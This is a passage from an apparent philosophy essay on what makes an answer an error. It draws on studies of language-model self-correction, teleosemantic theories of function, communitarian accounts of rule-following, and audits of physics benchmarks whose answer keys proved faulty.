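*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible reason why checking achieves so little. If a system's confidence comes entirely from the process that produced its answer, it will always be most confident in the answer it chose, so it can never detect its own errors. To do so, it needs a signal that is at least partly independent of that process. The paper starts from the observation that language models can detect some of their own errors. *The Validation Gap* (2025) examined a case close to the forgetful learner's. The models computed simple sums such as 5 + 8 perfectly but had trouble noticing a wrong sum in a text, apparently because different parts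 of the network did the computing and the checking. When the researchers connected these parts, the models detected many more errors.

Other experiments compare a model's own errors with the same errors from somebody else. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted a mistake, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the model's own reply or in the user's message. Tsui measured the difference as

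blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply ÷ accuracy when it is in the user's message).

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models without special reasoning training, so they recovered from mistakes in their own replies only about a third as often. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) kept the wording of a false claim but relabelled it as coming from outside instead of from the model's own thinking. Models then explicitly corrected the claim more often, by 23 to 93 percentage points, and the difference was significant in 10 of 12 settings.

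A model would not necessarily have made these planted errors itself. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training texts that rarely show people correcting themselves, and reduced it by 76% by training a model on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections. But *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* reports that training on artificial errors hardly improved self-correction, and that models that noticed a mistake often repeated it.

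A model can also correct an error without recognising it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026), a small study of older models, found that Claude 3 Haiku identified only 15 of its 148 wrong solutions as wrong, yet corrected 43 when asked to verify its work. It may have just solved those problems again. GPT-3.5 identified 137 of its 168 wrong solutions and corrected 45. However, Li tested detection only on wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored perfectly.

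Blackburn's condition requires only that a model be disposed to withdraw some answers and keep others, whether or not it recognises its error. The models come close to meeting it on the logic task, where they tend to abandon assignments that fail and keep those that work, but they do not clearly meet it on the reading questions. Zhang gave 11 models five differently worded instructions to reconsider the same first answers, and the more forceful instructions made them give up more right answers than wrong ones. Like the learner whose classmate can talk it into 41, a model whose final answer depends on how firmly someone tells it to think again has no single answer that it would keep after investigation, so the condition does not identify a standard for it.

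Accuracy scores also do not measure what Blackburn had in mind. The researchers call a revision harmful if it departs from the recorded answer, but the revision would be correct by the model's own standard if the model would keep it however it checked. A better test would measure which answers the model keeps after repeated checks by different methods.

The planted errors give more support to individualism. If a model lets "1 + 1 = 3" stand in its own reply but rejects it after the word "Wait", it was already disposed to withdraw the claim, like the learner who would cross out 28 if it ever counted. Changing the label so that the claim appears to come from another speaker works similarly. No second agent adds any information, so the change helps the model find an error that was already there by its own standard. This does not refute the community thesis, because the models learned from human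 writing and are not social isolates. If a model would keep a wrong answer however it checked, then under Blackburn's condition it is like the learner who never withdraws 28. Calling that answer the model's error requires a standard outside what the model is disposed to do.

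## The view that functions set the standard

Even a learner that would keep 28 no matter how it checked might be wrong by a standard it does not set. A stopped clock has failed because clocks are for telling the time, and a heart that cannot pump has failed whether or not anybody notices. Some philosophers explain mistakes in thought and language similarly, by what a thing or one of its parts is supposed to do.

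### The faulty adding machine

Kripke considered answering the sceptic by building an adding machine and saying that "+" means whatever function it computes. The sceptic can reply that the machine's past outputs fit quaddition as well as addition. If the machine printed 5 for 68 + 57, its owner would say that it had broken down, but as Feser explains in *Kripke contra computationalism* (2012), whether 5 is a malfunction depends on which program the machine is running, and that is what the sceptic wants to know. Gears slip and wires melt in real machines, and Kripke pointed out that a designer could intend to make use of this, so a machine that one person considers broken could be working just as another intended.

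Blackburn made a similar point by comparing two calculating machines. Suppose one engineer tries to build an adder but wires it badly, so it drops every carry, while another deliberately builds a machine that adds without carrying. The two machines could be identical in every part and every disposition. Both print 28 for 19 + 19, but only the badly wired adder has made an error. Blackburn concluded that the standard for a calculator has to come from outside it. He thought this need not be true of people, who are disposed to withdraw answers as well as to give them.

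For a calculator, the obvious outside source of the standard is the designer, but this assumes that the designer meant addition, and Kripke's sceptic would ask how the designer could mean that. The answer also fails for behaviour that nobody designed. Nobody programmed a child's arithmetic, and the engineers who train a neural network choose how it will learn but not the computations it ends up performing.

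### Purposes without a designer

Natural selection can give things purposes that nobody intended. Teleosemantics is the approach that explains mental content through functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), most of its proponents take a part's function to be whatever past parts of that type did that caused selection to favour them. The pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin because doing so helped our ancestors. A gland too damaged to secrete melatonin still has that function.

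Functions provide a standard that theories based on dispositions lacked. A damaged gland has no disposition to secrete melatonin, but it is still supposed to. Functions can also change. Selection once favoured the forelimbs of penguins' ancestors for flight, but a penguin's inability to fly does not mean its flippers are defective. Some versions of the theory therefore define functions only by recent selection.

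Ruth Millikan used biological purposes to answer Kripke in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (1990). A male hoverfly that sees a passing female does not fly straight at her. He turns away and accelerates along a line that will meet hers. Because females fly at a standard speed and males first notice them at a standard distance, the right turn depends only on how fast her image crosses his retina. If the image moves at ω degrees per second, the turn is roughly

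180° − ω/10.

Under the hoverfly rule, a male who sees an image moving at 200 degrees per second should turn 160 degrees. A sceptic can invent a "quoverfly" rule that gives the same turns except at some speed that no male has yet encountered. Past behaviour fits both rules. Millikan replied that past males caught females and had offspring because they conformed to the hoverfly rule, and that the invented exception adds nothing to this explanation. So the purpose of the male's turning mechanism is to produce turns that fit the hoverfly rule, and a male who turns at the wrong angle has failed, even at a speed that is new to his species.

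People did not evolve to add numbers, so Millikan needed a further step. She argued that selection gave us general abilities to learn and to form intentions, and that the particular products of these abilities derive their purposes from them. A person's intention to add can therefore have a purpose that no ancestor's intention had.

Millikan's answer is convincing about quus, since a special rule for numbers above 56 would play no part in explaining why adding has been useful. Whether the answer also works for f is less clear. Dropping the carry is a simpler procedure than addition, not addition with an unused exception, and it gives useful answers whenever no carry is needed. To find out whether the forgetful learner has the function of adding, we would have to look at how it came to work as it does.

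### What learning selects

Fred Dretske wanted to find what he called "nature's way of making a mistake". He considered ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes. The magnets pull the bacteria towards magnetic north and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they can survive. An experimenter who holds a bar magnet above them can lead them up to their deaths. If the magnetosomes' function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, they have misrepresented. But their function could instead be to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, in which case they have worked correctly.

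In 1986 Dretske proposed that an animal's own learning could settle such questions. Suppose a young jay eats a monarch butterfly, is sick, and from then on avoids anything that looks like one. Some state in the jay's brain now controls its behaviour because that state correlates with the presence of monarchs, so learning has given the state the function of indicating them. If a harmless look-alike triggers the state, the jay has made a mistake. Dretske also required that the animal be able to learn any number of new cues for the same thing. The bacteria have only the magnetic field to go by, but the jay might later learn to recognise monarchs by their smell or the plants they settle on, so its state could not represent a fixed list of cues.

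If Dretske is right, the jay could make mistakes even if it had grown up alone and learned which butterflies to avoid only by getting sick from eating them. It also would not need the concept of a mistake, which Davidson thought every believer must have.

Jerry Fodor had already objected to an earlier version of the theory, which held that the situations in which an animal learned to use a state fix what the state means. In *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (1984), he argued that nothing marks the point at which learning stops and use begins, and that even if something did, the learning period would not settle what the state means. No look-alike flew past while the jay was learning, but if one had, it would have triggered the same state. So the state was already tied to monarchs-or-look-alikes, and when the jay later avoids a look-alike, it is using the state just as it learned to.

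Dretske's later appeal to functions is a partial reply. A state gets its function from whatever caused learning to give it control, and look-alikes the jay never met had no part in that. If the jay had eaten one without getting sick, it might have learned something different. The sharp cut-off is then unnecessary, because learning can keep shaping a state's function for as long as there is feedback. But this does not help if the feedback never distinguished between the two candidates. Slater argues in *Naturalizing Semantics* that appealing to learning still does not give Dretske the possibility of misrepresentation he needs.

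Suppose the forgetful learner practised only on problems without carries, such as 12 + 13, and the teacher ticked every answer. Its method of adding each column separately survived because it earned ticks, but it would have earned the same ticks if the teacher had been marking for f. Its learning therefore does not give it the function of adding rather than computing f, and so gives no reason to call 28 an error.

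Suppose the teacher also set problems with carries and marked the learner's answers to them wrong, but the learner kept its method because it still got more than half of all the problems right. The method then survived because it often produced correct sums, so when it produces 28 it fails to do what it was retained for. Something can have a function without performing it every time, or even usually. Millikan often gave the example of sperm, whose function is to fertilise an egg even though very few ever do.

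Nicholas Shea developed this kind of account further in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). On Shea's theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a system has to produce some outcome robustly, meaning from different inputs and in different conditions. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes does not qualify, but one that also responds to light does, at least minimally. Something must also have stabilised the production of that outcome, such as natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to the system's survival. Finally, the system's internal parts must carry information about the world, or mirror its structure, in a way that helps produce the outcome.

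Learning from feedback can happen without a teacher. The castaway who cuts 28 pegs for 38 holes gets feedback from the ten empty holes. If she changes her method until the pegs fit, the method she keeps has the function of matching pegs to holes, and it can still fail the next time she uses it. A teacher's tick can also stabilise a method. Shea's theory therefore allows for both individual and social sources of a standard, depending on where the feedback came from. Some critics think the theory makes representation too easy to achieve, and a plant that responds to both temperature and light resembles the cases that worry them.

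### The frog and the fly

Knowing that selection shaped a system may not be enough to tell us when the system is in error. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things. Fodor imagined a pond in which all the flies, and nothing else, are small, dark and moving. Snapping at flies would be as useful there as snapping at small, dark, moving things, so we could describe the function of the frog's detector either way, and the choice affects what counts as a mistake.

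| What the frog's signal represents | A dark pellet rolls past | A small edible beetle walks past | A brain-damaged frog snaps at a hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog food (Millikan) | Error | Correct | Error |
| Something small, dark and moving (Karen Neander) | Correct | Correct | Error |
| A fly (Manolo Martínez) | Error | Error | Error |

Millikan bases her answer on what uses the signal, which is the system that catches prey. That system has helped frogs survive only when there was food where the signal indicated. Neander asks instead what the signal responds to. A frog's eyes cannot detect nutritional value, and selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no frog ever had. Martínez thinks the signal represents the natural kind that explains why these features usually occur together. Others accept that there is no single right answer in such simple cases. Karl Bergman compares the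 frog's signal to a vague word and argues that human beliefs need not be indeterminate in the same way.

On Millikan's account, a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet is wrong even though every part of it is working. Turing called this kind of mistake an error of conclusion. Such an error requires meaning, and Turing left open who has to supply it. Teleosemantics implies that nobody has to in the frog's case, because the history of frogs supplies it.

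Paul Pietroski's story about the kimu shows how strange the results can be. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation makes some of them enjoy seeing red. These kimu climb a hill every morning to watch the sunrise, which keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only for this reason. Pietroski thinks the kimu want to see something red, and would join a crowd of snorf if one of them carried a red flag. Millikan's theory implies that their brain state represents the absence of snorf, even if they would not recognise a snorf standing in front of them. Neander's theory implies, more naturally, that it represents red, but it also implies that a kimu walking towards the red flag has made no mistake about what is there.

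### Whose standard is a function?

Bloor thinks a norm must be a norm for the agent itself, which counts against using functions as the standard. A hoverfly has no idea of a correct turn. Biologists can compare its turn with the one that would have brought it to the female, but Bloor thinks the standard in that comparison is the biologists', not the fly's.

Millikan could reply that the hoverfly rule does not depend on biologists, since males that turned at the right angle left more offspring long before anyone studied them. Bloor can accept that the function is therefore a real feature of the fly and still deny that it is a norm. The more promising reply is that functional norms only describe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of teleosemantics regard these norms as descriptive, and they may all agree that nothing follows about what anyone ought to do. They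 need to explain only how a state can be false, and a belief can be false even if the believer has never thought about truth.

Learning makes the objection less pressing, since a learner's own failures affect what it does next. The jay changes its behaviour after getting sick. The castaway sees the empty holes and tries another method, so she treats her earlier result as a failure, at least in practice. Bloor could reply that changing one's behaviour is not the same as recognising that one was wrong, and this seems right about the jay. His objection therefore counts strongly against using functions to explain rule-following, which requires some understanding of what one is supposed to be doing, but it does not show that a creature without that understanding cannot misrepresent anything.

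Another objection is that the theory relies too heavily on the past. Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact physical copy of himself that comes into existence by accident, much like Ludwig's Robin. Swampman has no history of selection or learning, so standard teleosemantics implies that none of his states is true or false, even though he would talk exactly as Davidson did. Millikan and Neander accept this result. They compare it to the discovery that water is H₂O, which showed that something could look just like water without being water. Bence Nanay avoids the problem by defining functions without reference to history. He holds that a trait has a function if performing it *would* contribute to the organism's fitness, so Swampman could be wrong as soon as he existed.

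### What training selects

Training is a natural candidate for the process that gives a neural network its functions. A network's behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training repeatedly adjusts to make certain outputs more likely. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that this is enough like evolution to count as the kind of selection teleosemantics requires. It is harder to say what training selects a network's internal states *for*.

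*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) gives the most detailed answer. It distinguishes a language model's proximate function, predicting the next piece of text, from its ultimate functions, which are whatever the model is supposed to achieve by doing so. Unlike the proximate function, which concerns only text, an ultimate function could concern the world, for example if the model is supposed to describe it accurately.

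Coelho Mollo and Millière think that developers give models such functions by tuning them to human preferences. In their simplest example, judges compare pairs of replies and choose the one with more truths and fewer falsehoods. Training then makes the chosen replies more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Internal states that carry information about the world survive because they help the model produce accurate replies, so carrying that information becomes their function. The model may still get many things wrong, and its states then misrepresent the world, just as a damaged pineal gland malfunctions.

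Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, objected that preference tuning is too marginal to determine whether a system can talk about the world, since models are already impressive before developers tune them. Coelho Mollo and Millière replied that how impressive a system is and whether its states mean anything are separate questions, since some very simple organisms have meaningful states. The reply is good, and theories that base function on recent selection support it. If penguins' flippers could lose one function and gain another through later selection, tuning could give a new function to states that first developed to predict text.

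Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that predicting text can sometimes be enough. There are far more ways to describe a situation than situations, so a model that keeps track of the situation can predict many texts more efficiently than one that memorises wordings. Their main evidence is Othello-GPT, a network that researchers trained only to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. It developed internal states corresponding to whether each square was empty, its own or its opponent's. When Neel Nanda and colleagues changed one of these states, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the basic experiment with seven language models and found that all of them learned the board layout, with up to 99% accuracy.

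These experiments make it plausible that the networks can be wrong about the board, not just about the next move in a transcript. If a state that normally occurs when an opponent's piece is on a square appears when that square is empty, it has failed to do what made it useful for prediction. But Othello, unlike most of what people write about, has a fixed board and strict rules. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore limit their claim about pre-training, the initial stage of learning to predict text, to certain domains.

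Their theory implies that two identical networks can have different functions. They imagine a model that goes through only pre-training but by coincidence ends up with exactly the same parameters as one that developers have tuned for accuracy. The two models would give the same replies to every question. But the states that get their meaning from tuning in one model would lack that meaning in the other, so a false reply could involve a misrepresentation in only one of them. The case parallels Blackburn's pair of calculating machines, with training in place of the designer. Coelho Mollo and Millière also accept that a network whose random starting parameters happened to match those of a trained model would represent nothing, though even brief tuning would begin to change that.

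### Facts, word patterns or beliefs?

Others who apply teleosemantics to language models think training selects for something closer to language. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory analysed an algorithm that turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that words found in similar contexts get similar numbers. Mallory argues that an embedding describes the contexts in which a word appears and also directs what the system does next. On this view, the embedding for "goldfish" could be wrong about where the word belongs among other words, but not about the fish.

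*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, extends this kind of conclusion to whole models. It argues that the history of selection ties a pre-trained model's internal states to statistics about which words occur together. Tuning then redirects those states towards human beliefs, as expressed in texts and in people's judgments of the model's outputs. The paper also argues that understanding does not require states directed at the world, so it does not conclude that models understand nothing.

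Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, objects that teleosemantics became credible as an account of creatures whose ancestors had to find food and escape danger. Language models have instead been selected for linguistic adequacy, and the connection between their history and the world comes from human raters. A frog that snaps at too many pellets goes hungry, whereas a model that produces a falsehood is selected against in training only if a person or an automatic check rejects it.

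The disagreement resembles the one about the frog. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's example, the judges usually prefer a reply because they believe it, and they usually believe it because it is true. Neander's reasoning suggests that the model's states represent what the judges believe, since training cannot favour sensitivity to truths that affected no judgment. But Neander also argued that an animal's visual states represent objects rather than the light reflected from them, because selection favoured responding to the light *as a means* of responding to the objects. Similarly, training might favour agreement with the judges as a means of getting the facts right.

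Whether it does probably depends on how the judges work. If they look up the answers or run an experiment, their preferences follow the facts, and a model that agrees with them is tracking the facts too. If they rely on what everyone thinks, a model can please them by tracking common opinion. Developers also train models on mathematics and programming problems where a program can check the answers, so the reward doesn't depend on anyone's belief about a particular answer. The same model might therefore have some states that represent facts about arithmetic and others that represent only what people believe about history. Coelho Mollo and Millière restrict their own argument to domains in which tuning has emphasised factual accuracy.

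In a 2026 post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that because models have such unusual training histories, the models' states might represent features of the world that do not match any human concept. An answer that looks like a mistake about one of our categories could then be correct about one of the model's, which would make the model a real example of something like Kripke's bent speakers.

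### Functions fixed by present use

A calculator's standard came from people's intentions, and some philosophers think a trained network's does too. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, proposes that an AI system has a "deployment function" to do whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. On this view, a chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its training only rewarded it for predicting text.

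One difficulty is that nobody intends anything about a network's internal states, because nobody knows in advance what they will be. The abstract responds with the example of Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about these structures, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea. The abstract argues that the minerals had the function of forming the plates, because forming them contributed to what the concrete was for. Similarly, if a state inside a chatbot helps it answer questions by carrying information about Paris, then carrying that information is the state's function, and the state misrepresents when it fails to do so.

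The main argument for preferring deployment functions is that they fit what researchers want to explain. People who study the inside of a network usually want to know how its parts contribute to its current task and why it sometimes fails at that task. Its training history may not matter to them. On this view, the two models with identical parameters would have the same functions if people used them in the same way, and the accidental network could make mistakes as soon as somebody used it for a task.

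Deployment functions do not explain how meaning arises, since they depend on people who already have intentions. That is not a serious problem if the aim is only to explain the functions of artefacts. However, the definition seems to let too many uses determine a system's function. A gambler can use a random number generator to try to win, which would apparently give the generator the function of printing winning numbers. It would then malfunction every time the gambler lost, though it seems more natural to say that the gambler was relying on it for something it was never fit to do. The account needs some limit on which uses count, such as a requirement that the system be suited to the task or that its maker offered it for that purpose.

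### A popular falsehood

Suppose a user types "A goldfish's memory lasts about" and a language model adds "three seconds". Goldfish can remember things for months, so the completed sentence is false, though many people believe it. Whether the model has made an error depends on which function sets the standard.

During pre-training, the standard is the text that actually comes next. The model assigns a probability to each possible continuation, and the less probable it made the actual one, the larger its loss. Imagine that 70 of every 100 training texts with this opening continue with "three seconds" and the other 30 with "several months". If the model gives the falsehood probability p and the truth 1 − p, its average loss is

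L(p) = −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p).

The loss is lowest when p is 0.7, at about 0.61. A model that gave the truth a probability of 99% would predict these texts much worse, with a loss of about 3.23. If a model with the best possible predictions prints its most probable continuation, it will print the falsehood without having made any error of prediction. It might even contain a state that correctly tracks how long goldfish remember things, which it would need to predict what biologists write. But if the user had pasted in a page from a textbook on fish behaviour, the truth would be the more likely continuation, and a model that still favoured "three seconds" would be predicting badly.

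Rater approval gives a different standard, by which "three seconds" is an error if the raters check the facts and reject it. If they believe the story about goldfish, they will prefer that answer, and by this standard the model has done well. The developers may have told these raters to reward accuracy, in which case the raters have made a mistake, but training still made the falsehood more likely.

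One mistaken reward need not change a state's function. If a teacher carelessly marks 28 correct once, after marking many other sums properly, the learner's method can still have the function of producing sums. Popular falsehoods are harder to dismiss as accidents, because raters tend to share them. What most raters believe is true on most questions and false on a predictable set, much as f agrees with addition except when there is a carry. If these raters did all the judging, a model that followed popular belief would earn more approval than one that followed the facts. Its selection history would support the view that its states represent what people believe, and "three seconds" would be a correct report of that belief.

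Someone who uses the model as a source of facts has no such doubt. The answer is false, so the model has failed at the job they gave it, whatever its training rewarded. A novelist might use the same model to write lines for a character who gets everything wrong about animals, and for that purpose "three seconds" is a good answer. The deployment account implies that the model malfunctions in the first use and works properly in the second, even though it does the same thing in both. Bloor would say that neither standard is the model's own. That may be true of a model that never reconsiders. But if the model would withdraw "three seconds" and keep "several months" after checking in several ways, then "three seconds" was also wrong by the standard Blackburn described.

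## Whether a whole community can be wrong

Suppose the teacher and twenty-nine of the thirty pupils in a class drop the carry when they add. They write 28 for 19 + 19, and the other pupil writes 38. If the group's agreement makes an answer correct, the pupil who wrote 38 is wrong by definition and the group cannot be. The group can be wrong only if something other than its agreement makes 38 the right answer.

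This dilemma is a problem only for those who say that agreement makes answers correct. Kripke rejected that claim about sums. A defender of the past-tense thesis can also avoid the dilemma, since that thesis does not say that the community decides which answers are correct. Still, communitarians often explain the difference between seeming right and being right by what other people accept, which makes it hard to see how everyone could be wrong at once.

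### Seeming right to everyone

John McDowell argued that appealing to a community does not solve the individual's problem, because Wittgenstein's complaint about the solitary diarist applies to the whole group too. If a use of a word is correct whenever the community approves of it, then, in McDowell's words, "whatever is going to seem right to us is right".

In *Normativity and Community*, Kusch endorses Donna Summerfield's 1990 reply to the objection. She argued that even if there is no difference between how all of us go on and how we ought to go on, each member of a community can depart from the others. What seems right to a member can therefore differ from what is right, which is not possible for a solitary individual. Summerfield suspected that the objection treats the community as one big individual to whom things seem a certain way. Kusch agrees, and blames this mistake on a long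 habit of talking about group minds and collective wills when groups are really people interacting with one another.

This reply explains how one member of a class can be wrong, but not how the whole class can be. It also wrongly treats the pupil who wrote 38 as mistaken for disagreeing with the class. McDowell's point does not require a group mind, because it applies to each person who wrote 28. Each thinks 28 is correct and finds that nearly everyone else accepts it, so nothing in the others' verdicts counts against any of them.

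Kusch could answer that the agreement may not last, since the dissenting pupil can argue and the others may give in. But if agreement is the standard, 38 becomes correct only once the others agree, so the pupil's reasons could not have shown that it was already correct. That may be how a family settles whether a hangover excuses someone from a morning run, but it seems a poor description of a class that checks the answer with counters and finds 38 of them.

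McDowell thought that a shared practice can require something of its members that they do not all recognise. He did not conclude that individuals must supply their own standards. A common objection is that his view brings back platonism, the view that a rule's correct applications are somehow laid out before anyone makes them. *Recognizing the Ground that Lies before us as Ground* discusses this objection and argues that McDowell misreads Wittgenstein, but that the communitarian reading is not the only alternative.

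### The orchestra

Blackburn described a group whose agreement would be the standard. Suppose the players in an orchestra have no scores, follow no instructions from the past and regard all melodies as equally acceptable. A player alone could not play well or badly. But the orchestra may still have standards of harmony, so if most of the instruments are playing notes from a C major chord and one player plays a note that clashes, that player is wrong. The others can "turn on him" with no evidence beyond what they are all playing.

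If an orchestra has a score, its players can be in harmony with each other and still all be playing the wrong notes. Without a score, it would make no sense to tell them that everyone should have been playing in D major.

Blackburn thought that judgments are not like notes in the first orchestra. If everyone around him suddenly started to say that 57 + 68 is 5, he would still be correct to say 125. He would also be correct that daffodils are yellow, whatever the rest of the world said. He allowed an exception for judgments about the community itself. For example, what most gardeners say determines whether it is true that most gardeners call a certain flower a daffodil.

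Agreement still matters in arithmetic, because people could have used the plus sign for something else. Suppose that everyone had always dropped the carry. The bent description, which was hard to believe of one pupil, would then be a serious possibility. The plus sign might stand for f in this community, which would make 28 the right answer.

Blackburn's test of which answers an individual would keep after investigation also helps here. If the members of this community would count two piles of nineteen, get 38 and cross out 28, they meant addition and were all wrong. If they would still keep 28, they meant f and were right. So a community can be wrong about a sum if its members would accept a count over the answer they all wrote. Their shared use of the sign helps determine which question they are asking, but not the answer.

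### Brandom's refusal of a final judge

Brandom describes speakers as keeping score of what each of them is committed to, and he did not want the community to be a judge above them all. On his account, the verdict of the class is only the commitments of the people in it, and another scorekeeper can reject all of those commitments. The dissenting pupil can say, "Everyone thinks it's 28, but it's 38", without contradiction, because what the others will write is a separate question from what the sum is.

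But Brandom also thinks that people create norms through what they treat as correct. As Kiryushchenko (2016) explains in a dissertation on Brandom and McDowell, Brandom must then explain how what is correct differs from what every member of a community takes to be correct. As long as one pupil dissents, the class is wrong from at least that pupil's perspective, but if the pupil gives in, the error no longer appears in anyone's score.

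Brandom can reply that every scorekeeper still understands the difference between "we all accept this" and "this is so". That difference is enough to make sense of the idea that everyone might be wrong, but it does not explain what would make a unanimous group wrong.

Kusch criticises Brandom's account of objectivity, although they agree that a community is not a superior kind of individual. The disagreement is clear from Kusch's view that, in following a rule, being right differs from seeming right only where other people may refuse to accept what someone allows. If a scorekeeper thinks "perhaps we are all wrong" in a group where nobody would ever object, then on Kusch's premises that thought would not be about anything. His view implies that a group in complete agreement cannot be wrong unless somebody could dissent. Even then, it is unclear why the dissenter should be right.

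### People who reject a whole practice

Communities sometimes conclude that they were wrong about something everyone used to accept. Roth (2003) argues in *Mistakes* that theories built on shared rules cannot explain this. One of his targets is Peter Winch, who held in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958) that shared rules make social practices what they are. Winch thought that people can follow a rule only if they can also make a mistake, so his theory allows for a member who breaks a rule. But he denied that anyone could call another culture's practice mistaken except in that culture's own terms. His best-known example was the magic of the Azande, a people of Central Africa.

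Alasdair MacIntyre asked why the Azande could not recognize for themselves that their beliefs about magic were wrong. John Horton later made the same point using the example of someone who loses their Christian faith. This person thinks their former beliefs are false, rather than feeling like a cricket fan who has taken up baseball, and their Christian friends think the new opinion is false. Both sides believe there is a right answer, but Winch seems committed to saying there is not.

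Roth also argues that mistakes do not require shared rules, although rules require the possibility of mistakes. He gives the example of a contestant on a television dating show who tries to impress someone and fails. No rule specifies which remarks are impressive, yet the attempt was a mistake. In another example, from the philosopher J. L. Austin, a man means to shoot his own donkey but shoots and kills his neighbour's, thinking it is his.

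A communitarian could reply that nobody can mistake one donkey for another without the concept of a donkey, which people learn from each other. So the examples do not refute the claim that concepts depend on a community. But they suggest that what makes a belief mistaken need not be a fact about the community, since which animal the man hit does not depend on what his village thinks.

Roth makes a different version of his charge against Bloor, who holds that the past uses of a word do not determine its future uses. But everything resembles everything else in some respect, so a word could gradually come to apply to anything, and no use of it would be a mistake. Bloor saw this problem and tried to solve it by appealing to standard examples and an innate sense of similarity. Roth replies that if these settle how to apply the word next time, Bloor has given up his theory, and if they do not,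 Bloor still cannot say in advance what would count as a mistake. Roth adds that if the sense of similarity is innate, it is unclear why society is needed.

Bloor might accept that nobody can say in advance whether a use is a mistake, and hold that it becomes one when the community rejects it. That works reasonably well for slang. But for the class that drops the carry, it implies that 28 was not a mistake until somebody successfully objected, which is the difficulty Kusch had.

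A community can also be wrong about the categories it uses. Roth mentions neurasthenia, a diagnosis that doctors no longer use. People still faint, but doctors do not regard their fainting as a sign of that illness. Two doctors in 1890 might have agreed on which patients had neurasthenia and both been wrong that the disease existed. So perfect agreement on how to label cases does not show that the labels are correct.

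### When the answer key is wrong

An answer key makes somebody's judgment the standard for marking everyone else. Tests of AI systems have produced many cases where a system disagreed with the key and the examiners had to decide which was wrong.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, checking their answers against solutions supplied by specialists. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day without AI. The best agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at first appeared to have failed several problems that it had solved correctly. When the researchers consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and in every such case the corrected solution agreed with Astra's answer. With web access, the agent solved 49 of the 50 problems.

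The specialists and the researchers reached a new agreement by going back over the physics. A communitarian could say that this was only a change of agreement, but the specialists had written the key, so if their agreement had been the standard, they would have had nothing to correct. The case shows that the people with the authority to set the standard treated their own answers as open to correction by a calculation. It does not show that a whole community was wrong, since only a few people can have worked on each unpublished solution.

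The researchers went back to the solutions only when Astra and a specialist disagreed, so the method would have missed any mistake that both had made and counted it as a success. Such mistakes are possible, since some of the specialists had used AI tools to help solve their problems.

With web access, Astra failed only one problem, which no other agent solved either. The task was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. The problem's author knew which equation had produced the curve, and the agents had to work backwards. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution involves some play on the terms of the question. The case for calling the agents wrong is weaker here, because they were partly trying to guess what the author had in mind.

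Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) conducted a larger audit, covering six sets of physics questions, in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol 502 questions from four of the sets, and the original marking systems rejected its answers to 250 of them. Physics PhD students then judged what had gone wrong on those 250.

| Why the marking system rejected the answer | Questions | Share |
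|---|---|---|
| The question or the recorded answer was faulty | 143 | 57.2% |
| The marking system rejected a correct answer | 95 | 38.0% |
| The model was wrong | 12 | 4.8% |

The second row mostly reflects crude matching. One program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6P/18. The first row matters more here, but it counts ambiguous questions as well as wrong keys. The students used that category whenever the question or key was faulty, even if the model might also have erred. They had also seen a preliminary review written by an AI system, which could have influenced them.

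These figures also don't give an error rate for whole sets of questions, because the students looked only at rejected answers. In the other two sets, specialists checked questions regardless of how the model had answered, and found faults in 30 of 50 in one set and 21 of 56 in the other. Anthropic separately obtained expert corrections to 31 problem statements in the second of these sets, so the high rate is unlikely to be due only to one team's strictness.

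Some of the faults are easy to check. One question asked for (1 − cos *a*)/(1 − cos *b*), where *a* and *b* were angles between stars, and the answer key gave a negative number. A cosine is never greater than 1, so this ratio cannot be negative. The solution had the right formula but contained an arithmetic error.

Another question concerned an object on a spring that moves against a resisting force. At a certain level of resistance, called critical damping, the object settles as fast as it can without overshooting. The question asked whether the object could ever return to its resting point sooner with less resistance. The answer key had "no" and the model answered "yes". The reviewer sided with the model, because an object with less resistance may reach the resting point sooner and then swing past it. A whole class could easily make the same mistake by remembering that critical damping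 is "fastest" and forgetting the condition about overshooting, and solving the equation of motion would show that they were all wrong.

A third question asked for the energy of a magnetic system without saying which of two common ways of writing spin it used. The two conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four. Physicists can make one convention standard by agreeing to use it, but they can still all get the energy wrong under that convention.

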